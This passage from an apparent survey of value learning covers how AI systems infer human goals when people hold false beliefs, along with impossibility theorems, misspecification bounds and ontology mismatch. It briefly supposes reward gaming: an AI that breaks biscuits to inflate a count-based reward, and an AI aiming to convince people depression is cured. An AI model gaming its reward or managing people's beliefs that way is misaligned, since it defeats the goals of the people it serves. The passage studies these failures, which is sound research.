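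Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this does not help. For a person who always presses the right-hand switch, the simplest explanations include these:

- She has no goal, and her planner presses the right-hand switch whatever the reward.
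- Her reward is 1 for pressing the right-hand switch and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for pressing the right-hand switch and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

No other explanation can be much simpler than the ones above. If a planner p and a reward R fit her behaviour, running p on R gives her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of those explanations. The reward −R also fits when paired with a planner that negates every reward before applying p, and this program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal sensibly from one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.

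These proofs hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would have this property. They also argue, without proof, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The result about the reversed goal does not rely on this argument.

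The theorem still allows goals to be inferred from stronger assumptions. People infer each other's goals all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The assumption that 99 people in 100 want the safe state is one example. It is still an open question how little an AI needs to assume to infer people's goals.

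### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two sets of assumptions. In both, the person plans the same way in similar environments. One set adds that the AI knows her goal in some of those environments, and the other adds that her planning is close to optimal.

The researchers used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the AI knows the person's goals on some tasks, it trains the network on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward on each new task until the network's output matches the person's behaviour. If it knows none of the goals, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

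They tested this on 12 simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids. Some were short-sighted or changed their preferences over time. Others had false beliefs about the dynamics, such as an overconfident person who thought that the most likely result of each move was even more likely than it was. The AI planned optimally for the reward it had inferred, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward it obtained, in per cent:

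| Person | AI assumes optimal choices | AI assumes Boltzmann choices | AI learns the planner from known goals | AI learns both, starting from an optimal planner | AI learns both from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| overconfident, with random slips | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |

The results in the last column are what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. But the AI that learned both from scratch also predicted behaviour best. On new maps, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the next best version. Choosing the explanation that best predicted people's behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one that was useless for helping them.

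Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an inexact planner, and its errors lost more reward than learning gained. With an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choices, the AI obtained 98.1 per cent of the reward when it learned from an optimal person, about ten points more than with the learned planners. It also obtained 97.5 per cent when it learned from the overconfident person without modelling her overconfidence, but only 8.7 per cent when she also made random slips. In these grids, a mild false belief alone reduced the reward only slightly.

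### Inferring beliefs and goals from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, let the AI learn what a person believes about the dynamics but fix how she plans. Their algorithm, GeReL, learns from her ratings of a robot's behaviour. It assumes that she works out the policy π that the robot should follow, given her reward function and her beliefs about the robot, and rates a behaviour of n steps by

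rating = highest possible rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n).

The algorithm then searches for the distributions over rewards and beliefs that best explain her ratings.

In one test, a simulated person rated a robot on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. She wrongly thought the commands for up and down were reversed. The algorithm learned a reward at a distance of 12.2 from the true one. A version that assumed her beliefs were correct learned a reward at a distance of 26.7, which was roughly the opposite of what she wanted.

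Gong and Zhang also ran a user study with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can use an umbrella in the rain, but may then spill the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses for each. Before seeing the robots work, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee (3.58 on a 5-point scale, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot, p = 0.047), though in the simulation it was less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). GeReL correctly inferred the direction of both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. But each participant rated only seven behaviours, so the results probably depended heavily on the algorithm's initial assumptions.

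Gong and Zhang reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the impossibility theorem applies only when the planner is unknown. If the planner is fixed, the AI can't connect any reward to any behaviour by inventing a new planner. That is correct, but they concede that more than one combination of reward and belief may still fit the behaviour. In the room with two switches, the planner is fixed as Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and two explanations fit. GeReL's ratings wouldn't distinguish them either, because the predicted rating depends only on the policy π, which is the same for both. A grid offers more clues, such as what the person wants the robot to do next to a wall.

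### Choosing between stretches of behaviour

Marklund and Van Roy get further by using a different source of information. Their person compares short stretches of behaviour, each of which shows both the actions and the states that followed. What an AI can learn from her choices depends on how it thinks she scores a stretch:

| Score | How she calculates it | Role of her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| partial return | adds up the rewards in the stretch | none |
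| cumulative advantage | adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available | affect the score of every action |
| bootstrapped return | adds up the rewards in the stretch, plus her estimate V of the reward still to come | affect only the estimate for the final state |

Her beliefs enter the bootstrapped return, the score from the earlier treasure example, only through V, her estimate of the end state's value. If two stretches end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels, so her choice depends only on the rewards.

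The guarantee depends on two axioms about her preferences. The first is that a reward function r represents her preferences over whole futures, including gambles between them. Roughly, she prefers the future whose expected total reward is higher when later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones. The second is that she chooses between stretches by imagining how they continue, under some policy π and some dynamics P, true or false. She prefers stretch h to stretch h′ exactly when she prefers the future that begins with h and continues under π and P to the one that begins with h′ and continues the same way.

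Under the *alignment theorem*, some pair (r, V) reproduces all her choices between stretches, and r correctly expresses her preferences over whole futures in every such pair. An AI with unlimited comparisons can therefore fit any such pair, discard V, and plan with r under the real dynamics.

In the experiment, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls. The other believed that it could leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. They compared stretches of length 3 and often made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 rewards and 25 values to learn.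 The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out all pairs of stretches that ended in the same state. Learning slowed when they multiplied V by 2, 4 or 8, and sped up when all the stretches ended in the same state.

The axioms exclude some important cases. The second requires that, in the future she imagines, the robot's starting point doesn't affect how often it visits each state in the long run. Someone who thinks one press makes a room safe or unsafe for ever violates this axiom, and no finite V can represent a permanent difference when future rewards count almost as much as present ones. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary states and actions covers some excluded cases, such as a person who ignores the future. The model also assumes that the reward depends on states she can see, and that watching a stretch doesn't change her beliefs. But a person who saw the robot bump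 into the left-hand wall might stop believing it could pass through.

The result also depends on how people choose. If they use partial return, the bootstrapped model still recovers their goals, because partial return is the bootstrapped return with V = 0. But if they use cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models is sure to recover their goals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a study in which regret, the negative of cumulative advantage, predicted people's choices better than partial return did. People may therefore choose by cumulative advantage, although the study doesn't settle whether the bootstrapped return would predict their choices better still.

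### Why the type of feedback matters

Demonstrations require a person to predict more than comparisons do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give the usual model of each in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The probability of a demonstrated action depends on its value, which includes the expected reward from the states that may follow. The probability of preferring one trajectory to another follows the formula given earlier for human evaluators, but uses each trajectory's actual total reward instead of the total the evaluator expects. The comparison model contains no dynamics because the trajectories have already happened.

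Comparing recordings, like observing a task with a known goal, can help the AI tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. In the room, the AI could show the person one recording in which someone presses the left-hand switch and the room becomes safe, and another in which someone presses the right-hand switch and the room becomes unsafe. If she wants the safe state, she chooses the first recording with probability 0.88, whatever she previously believed about the switches. After three such choices, the AI assigns probability 0.998 to her wanting the safe state. Suppose she had also pressed the right-hand switch three times before seeing the recordings, and that one person in ten mixes up the switches. The AI then assigns probability 0.96 to her having mixed them up and 0.98 to her wanting the safe state.

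An AI that learns only from demonstrations can't make up for a person's false beliefs by treating the person as less rational. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β, a measure of how rational a person's choices are, from tasks with known rewards and then used it to infer unknown rewards. This helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven real users, participants answered comparisons almost perfectly and had more trouble with demonstrations, though the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery.

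Comparisons lose their advantage when people have to judge something that hasn't happened yet. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial in which 211 participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route past cliff edges. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal stayed the same, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan. Participants chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles to stop the elf and make it plan again. In all three tasks, the instructions changed participants' beliefs about the risk of slipping, which in turn affected their feedback. A standard algorithm would have attributed the difference in feedback to different goals.

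The trial doesn't contradict the argument about finished trajectories, because the participants compared plans. If the AI had shown them the elf arriving safely or falling, they would have had less to predict. The need for prediction is harder to remove from emergency stops. In the model used by *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a person decides whether to stop a robot by comparing the reward of halting with the reward of the path it would otherwise take. She has to predict that path because the stop is meant to prevent it.

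The AI can also ask about beliefs directly. *RENEW* (2026) asks people which of two imagined trajectories is more realistic, instead of which they prefer. Someone who wants a robot to arrive quickly may prefer a trajectory in which it passes through a wall, but she will still call it unrealistic. In the room, a person who believes the switches are reversed would say that pressing the right-hand switch realistically leads to the safe state, which reveals her belief whatever her goal is. *RENEW* uses such answers to repair the AI's own model of the dynamics, so if the AI trusted her answer, its model would have the switches reversed too.

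## How much damage does a small error about the human's model do?

To infer a person's goal, an AI has to make assumptions about her beliefs and choices, and these will never be exactly right. For example, it may assume she expects an action to work 51 per cent of the time when she expects 50. Researchers have asked whether a small error like this leads the AI to infer a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one, and they have proved theorems that seem to support both answers.

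### No guarantee in the worst case

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an AI that assumes the wrong dynamics can't be sure that the reward it infers has exactly the same best policies as the person's true reward. They presumed that a small error would at least lead to similar policies, and left the question for later work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error comes with no guarantee of similar policies.

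They call what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner a *behavioural model*. The AI assumes the person follows one model, f, but she follows another, g. The AI observes her behaviour and picks a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if every reward the AI could pick is within ε of her true reward. The definition also requires that the error would stay within ε if f were correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f.

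The STARC distance between two reward functions depends on how they rank policies. It removes differences that can't affect the ranking and rescales both functions to the same size. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means they are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. When the distance is small, an AI that optimises the inferred reward can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

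Their theorem on dynamics shows that if the AI assumes one transition function and the person plans with another, f is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two functions are. The AI's guarantee is then no better than what a randomly chosen reward function would usually achieve. The theorem covers models of people as optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and almost any other model in which people judge an action by its expected reward.

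The theorem relies on rewards that cancel out in the person's model but not in the AI's. Suppose pressing a button lights either a red or a green lamp, and the person thinks the two are equally likely. Now add 1,000 to her reward if the press lights the red lamp, and subtract 1,000 if it lights the green one. The two changes cancel in her model, so she behaves as before. If the AI thinks the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of red, the same changes make each press worth 510 − 490 = 20 in its model. With the signs reversed, each press is worth −20, and her behaviour is still the same. If nothing else in the task is worth more than 10, the AI should always press the button in the first case and never in the second, but it can't tell the two cases apart from her behaviour. A smaller disagreement doesn't solve the problem, because at odds of 50.1 to 49.9 a change of 10,000 has the same effect.

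The general proof works the same way. If the person's model of the dynamics differs from the real dynamics anywhere, there is a reward R† whose expected value is 0 for every action in her model, but not in the real world. She behaves identically under R† and −R†, so the AI infers the same reward from both. In the real world, R† and −R† rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, and the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them. As with potential shaping, even an AI that knew her beliefs exactly could not tell the two apart.

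If the disagreement about dynamics is larger, the rewards can be ordinary in size. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose floor the person thinks is slippery, so she expects a move to the right to take her straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function pays 1 for each of these results, and another pays −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. She expects both to pay 1 on average, so she likes moving right in either case. If the floor isn't slippery, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

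Skalse and Abate also show that a Boltzmann model is robust to any mistake about β, because with unlimited data a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. But any mistake about the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee, just as a mistake about the dynamics does.

### A bound under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also found a bad case. When actions vary continuously, they can take any data and construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the AI's model, but whose goal the AI gets badly wrong. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the person has to behave oddly at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe.

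Their main theorem rules out such people. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ the ones the AI infers. The person follows the policy π*, and the AI assumes that she follows π̃. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

The expectation on the left is over the data the AI might collect, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence between the AI's model and the person's real behaviour halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

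The theorem assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that π* and π̃ are *strongly log-concave*. This second condition means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone switch to it from vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back.

Log-concavity can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An AI that sees the person move up has two separate ranges of θ to choose from, and a slight change in its model could move its estimate from one to the other.

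The assumption as stated also fails if there is even one state where the person's choice doesn't depend on her goal, because the curve for that state is flat. But the proof seems to require curvature only on average over the data, which is easier to satisfy.

For false beliefs about dynamics, they also bound the divergence itself:

E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

|A| is the number of actions, and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. Δ is the difference between the person's dynamics and the AI's, measured as in the bound for the Helper-AI problem. For the button with two lamps, Δ is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 16 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms.

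This bound is too loose to be reassuring. At 16 nats, the person's actions would typically be about nine million times as likely under her real policy as under the AI's model. An AI that knew nothing and assumed she chose each of the four actions with equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The bound is below 1.39 nats only when Δ is less than about 0.0017. A more careful proof removes the factor |A|, but the bound would still be 4 nats. The bound on the squared error in the reward is the divergence bound multiplied by 2/c, and c is usually unknown.

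### What the experiments found

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the error in the AI's inference grew gradually as the human's belief became less accurate. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth θ = 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava along the way. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction, but she thought the chance was lower, so she took the risky route to the goal too readily. The AI inferred θ from her behaviour, assuming that she knew the real odds. The same false belief caused a much larger error on one map than on the others, but it also changed her behaviour more there. The change in behaviour therefore predicted the error in θ better than the size of the false belief did.

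They found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander where the AI had to infer the position of the landing pad. One simulated player was wrong about how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and another was still learning the game.

They also collected play from 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the AI a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The larger the share of the human policy, the more accurately the AI inferred the pad's position.

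This is only modest evidence about real people. Mixing in the right answer guarantees that the AI's model improves steadily, whereas a real attempt to model people could fix one error and introduce another. The AI in all these experiments also had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. It could not have inferred a reward like the one for the lamps, because its options included no such reward.

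### Why both results can be true

The rewards in Skalse and Abate's proof break both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. Adding any multiple of R† to the person's reward leaves her behaviour unchanged, so no single reward fits best, and the probability of each action is flat rather than curved in that direction. Hong and colleagues set aside the lack of a single best-fitting reward because they regard it as separate from sensitivity to a wrong model. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward.

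Restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. The reward for the lamps depends on which lamp lights up after one particular press. Suppose instead that the reward could depend only on which lamp is on, and that a second button always lit the red one. A person who valued the red lamp at 1,000 would press the second button whenever she could, and the AI would learn what she wanted.

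The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which makes rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome almost identical, although they lead to opposite actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the parameters doesn't guarantee good performance, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards.

STARC detects the change of sign but doesn't account for the size of the reward. If no reward can exceed 1, the largest version of the lamp reward makes each press worth only 0.02. STARC would still rate reversing that reward as the worst possible error if nothing else in the task mattered. A designer who knows the scale of the rewards might reasonably not worry about 0.02.

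Finally, Skalse and Abate's guarantee must hold for every possible reward, so a single bad pair breaks it, whereas Hong and colleagues average over the data that one person with one reward would produce. Neither paper estimates how often real people have rewards like R†. Such rewards seem rare for lamps but are easier to imagine for a gamble, where a person's stake may be large and her estimate of the odds slightly wrong.

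### Acting well without the right reward

An AI that acts in the same situation as the person it observed may not need to infer her reward correctly. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that watches an expert whose world works differently, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different model of car. The learner chooses the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. If rewards depend only on the state, this policy earns the same reward as the expert's, whatever the reward function is.

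They prove that, compared with learning from an expert in its own world, the learner's total reward changes by at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d measures the difference in dynamics in the same way as Δ. With the earlier numbers, this is 1.8, while the total can range from −10 to 10. This bound is far more informative than 16 nats. It does assume that the learner can match the expert's visits, which is sometimes impossible when the dynamics differ.

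A learner that matches the expert's state visits can still behave oddly. In a simplified version of their example, the expert heads for a state worth 1 per step, but 1 per cent of attempts end in a state worth −1 per step, and neither state can be left. The learner's own world has no such accidents, so to match the expert's visits it deliberately goes to the bad state 1 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected total by 0.18.

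Viano and colleagues address this with a learner that plans as if an opponent sometimes took control and made the worst possible move. If the opponent acts 1 per cent of the time, the learner attributes the expert's accidents to the opponent and always heads for the good state itself. In tests on five kinds of grid, the standard learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to the performance of an AI that knew the true reward. When the mismatch was small, the robust learner could do slightly worse because it was too cautious. Its proven guarantee is also weaker, 3.8 instead of 1.8 with the same numbers, so the evidence in its favour comes from the example and the tests.

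The expert in this work has correct beliefs about her own world. But a person with false beliefs acts in the same world as the AI, and the states she visits reflect her mistakes. In the room with two switches, such a person ends up in the unsafe state 88 per cent of the time, and a learner that matched her visits would do the same.

If her beliefs are only slightly wrong, though, a similar calculation shows that the damage is limited. A person who plans perfectly with dynamics that are off by 0.02 loses at most 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. An AI that fits a Boltzmann model to enough of her behaviour, and then plans with the dynamics it assumed she was using, will choose the action she chose most often in each state. If it has the same actions available, it repeats her systematic errors but doesn't add to them. For the two switches, the difference in dynamics is 2, the largest possible, so the limit is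 too high to rule out any loss.

This protection disappears when the AI uses the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics, which is the usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. Rewards that explain the same behaviour can then favour different actions.

### When different goals lead to different actions

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors about behaviour, whatever their cause, can be tolerated exactly when reward functions that are far apart lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model satisfies this condition for all reward functions, because two people with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random. But a task with only a few possible goals may come close to satisfying it, especially if the person tries to make her goal clear.

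Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a wrong model of human behaviour matters in a simulated cooking game with four recipes and three ingredients. Some of the simulated humans taught the robot by choosing informative actions, while others cooked as if the robot were not learning from them. Within each group, some were perfectly rational and others were Boltzmann-rational. The researchers paired each type of human with robots that expected each type, and recorded how often they made the right dish, in per cent:

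| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a Boltzmann teacher | Robot expects a rational non-teacher | Robot expects a Boltzmann non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Boltzmann teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| rational non-teacher | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Boltzmann non-teacher | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's model of it. Averaged over the four robots, success ranged from 94 per cent with the rational teacher to 41 per cent with the Boltzmann non-teacher. Averaged over the four humans, it ranged from 66 to 77 per cent, depending on the robot. Teaching helps because it makes different goals lead to different actions. In a version with two recipes, a teacher who wants soup adds tomatoes straight away, and one who wants a sandwich waits, even though waiting would waste a turn if she were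 cooking alone.

In a pilot study with 12 people, Malik and colleagues found that a robot that expected people to teach it did significantly better than a standard robot when there were five recipes, but not when there were fewer. Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots.

The table covers errors about how people choose, not about what they believe. All the simulated humans knew what each action did.

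### What a designer can check

A designer can choose which rewards the AI considers, calculate whether two very different ones would produce nearly the same behaviour under the assumed model, and check that model for log-concavity. Checking the real person for log-concavity is harder, because the property describes how she would act under many different goals. Tasks with known goals, like the ones Reddy and colleagues used, could provide some evidence of this and a rough estimate of Δ. But no calculation can show that her true reward is among the ones the AI considers. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could unknowingly end up with a catastrophically wrong reward.

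A more direct test is to vary the assumed beliefs slightly and see whether the AI's plan changes. Suppose the AI is considering a reward function that gives 1,000 for the red lamp and −1,000 for the green one. Under that function, pressing the button is worth 20 if the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of red, nothing if they are even, and −20 if they are 49 to 51. If the AI can't estimate the odds that precisely, it should ask the person about the lamps before pressing the button.

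## When the human and the AI do not share a state space

If the human and the AI describe the world in different terms, a reward function written for the human's model may not assign a number to every state in the AI's model. This problem did not arise in the disagreements discussed so far, because both used the same states.

Suppose a woman asks an AI to keep as many biscuits as possible in a bag. In her model, a state is the number of biscuits in the bag, n, and her reward is r(n) = n. The AI's model contains only particles, and its state x lists their positions. r(x) is undefined, because r takes a number of biscuits and x is a list of positions. The AI has to supply a map c from its states to hers, and can then use r(c(x)) as its reward.

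More than one map from the AI's states to the human's may fit everything she has told the AI. One map counts separate clumps of particles. Another divides the total mass of the clumps by the mass of a biscuit. Both give the same number for any bag of whole biscuits. But if the AI snaps three biscuits in half, the first map gives six and the second still gives three, so an AI with the first map could double its reward by breaking them all. If biscuits never break in the human's model, that model doesn't determine which map is right.

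### When the human's model is an abstraction of the AI's

In the easy case, each AI state corresponds to exactly one human state, the AI knows the map c, and both models have the same actions. Her model is an exact *abstraction* of the AI's if, for every AI state x, action a and human state s′,

Σ Tᴬ(x′ | x, a) = Tᴴ(s′ | c(x), a),

where Tᴬ and Tᴴ are the AI's and the human's dynamics, and the sum runs over all AI states x′ with c(x′) = s′. This means that the chances of each future number of biscuits depend only on the current number and the action, whatever the particles are doing. The AI can then ignore the particles. A policy that is best in her model is also best in the AI's model under the reward r(c(x)), and the standard methods for assistance games work as before.

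The equation may fail only because her probabilities are wrong, while the true probabilities still depend only on the number of biscuits. If so, the AI can replace its particle model with a correct model of biscuits and use the methods for people with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. Expectation sets carry over too, because a limit on visits to one of her states becomes a limit on total visits to the AI states that map to it.

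Hidden details are harder to deal with. Suppose one bag in ten has a weak seam that she doesn't know about, and a weak bag drops its biscuits when someone lifts it. To her, lifting a bag seems to have a 10 per cent chance of losing the biscuits. But an AI that chooses the bags can change this figure to 0 or 100 per cent, so no single Tᴴ is correct for everything the AI might do. The AI should interpret her choices using the 10 per cent she expects, and plan using its own knowledge of the seams.

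The map can also send two AI states to the same human state when the difference between them matters to the human. Suppose some biscuits carry harmful bacteria, and the human has never heard of bacteria. Eating a biscuit is worth 1 to her, and being ill the next day is worth −10. In her model, illness strikes at random, so she values all the biscuits equally. The AI's dynamics model predicts that eating a contaminated biscuit leads to a state that maps to "ill". With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI values eating that biscuit at 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 and keeps it away from her, even though her reward function has no term for bacteria.

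This supports an optimistic view that events people can't describe matter mainly through consequences they can describe. But the AI has to plan far enough ahead to include those consequences, and some things may matter in themselves. If making the biscuits wiped out a species she had never heard of, she might mind a great deal once she knew. An AI that uses r(c(x)) gives the species no weight if c maps the outcomes with and without the extinction to the same state.

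### Values that refer to things in the human's model

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this difficulty affects most of what people care about. A person's world model contains *latent variables*, which she infers but doesn't observe directly. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light and sound that reach her. Wentworth claims that a person's values are a function of these latent variables. She wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her, so her values aren't a function of her sense data or her estimates of the latent variables. They also aren't a function of a complete physical description of the world, since people had values before they knew about quantum fields.

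Some latent variables in the human's model may correspond to nothing in the AI's model or in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses her model can represent what she values but may predict badly, while a better model may not contain the variables her values depend on.

Asking the human to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and she ranks a world low when she notices a mass grave. The AI may conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their consequences with her own model, which may be unable to represent those consequences. A premodern thinker, for instance, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

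*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a less exotic example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI models these phenomena in detail but has no variable for depression. The people it helps want to eliminate depression and can't follow the AI's model. The AI should not aim to convince them that depression is cured, and it would perform poorly if it used their model instead. Demski credits Wentworth with the idea of finding the most faithful translation between the two models, but objects that even the best translation may be bad. In that case, the AI should fail gracefully instead of relying on it.

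Demski proposes that the AI use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about. A patient can believe that a leading psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimate should therefore correlate with the latent variable in the patient's model, rather than with the patient's own estimate of that variable.

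The difference can be large. Suppose she thinks she recognises depression correctly 80 per cent of the time and the AI does so 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. She expects them to agree in only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 per cent of cases. An AI trained to agree with her would score higher by copying her mistakes, which would lower its accuracy to 80 per cent. Demski's criterion avoids this, but it depends on her having good reasons to trust the AI.

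An AI can't track the happiness of ghosts if ghosts don't exist. Demski imagines someone whose belief in ghosts underlies her reasons for being honest and caring for her family. When she learns the truth, she might keep those values, drop every value she had justified by ghosts, or keep only the values she would have come to hold anyway. Each reaction gives the AI a different reward function. Demski argues that she might not trust her first reaction and would need philosophical help to decide, so the AI shouldn't just predict that reaction and treat it as her true values.

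A reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggests a formal way to define the reward in every model an agent considers. The method starts with a rough model in the person's terms. For each state and action, this model gives a set of allowed probability distributions instead of a single one. Each more detailed model has an *interpretation map* ι into the rough one, and its predictions, once mapped, must stay within the allowed sets. The reward of a detailed state x is then r(ι(x)), where r is the reward function on the rough model's states.

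This handles the weak seams well. The rough model allows any probability of losing the biscuits, and a detailed model can explain the loss with the weak seam. But the rough model never changes, so the agent can't consider a theory that doesn't fit it, however well that theory predicts. The reviewer therefore wants the rough model to be loose enough to fit many possible worlds.

### Computing a map from the structure of the models

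An agent can face the same problem alone if it replaces its own world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states or objects an agent uses to describe the world. For example, a programmer might define a robot's goal by the movement of atoms, and the robot might then adopt a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms.

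de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability distribution over states in the old one. The new utility of a state is its expected old utility under φ. A second map ψ goes from the old model to the new. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, for instance, the agent translates its state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back. The maps should minimise the total error

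Σ KL(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ KL(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The sums run over actions a. T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Each KL term is the sum of the divergences over all states.

In the test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, started from random maps, found several solutions, and the best of ten runs matched the cells as follows:

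| Cell in the five-cell model | Matching cell in the four-cell model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 for the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as it should be. The correct translation is less clear for a goal in the middle. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the third of the five cells a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth, one step from the right-hand end. But the programmer might have wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, in the third cell, and the programmer's intention can't be determined from the structure of the corridors.

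The method could also help an AI translate a human's goal, with her model as the old one and its own as the new one. But de Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference, so the method can fail for the person who has the two switches reversed. Suppose the safe and unsafe states look the same to her. A map that sends the real unsafe state to her safe state, and the real safe state to her unsafe one, then makes the two models match with zero total error. An AI that used this map would bring about the unsafe state, because it would have treated her false belief as a difference in how the two models label states.

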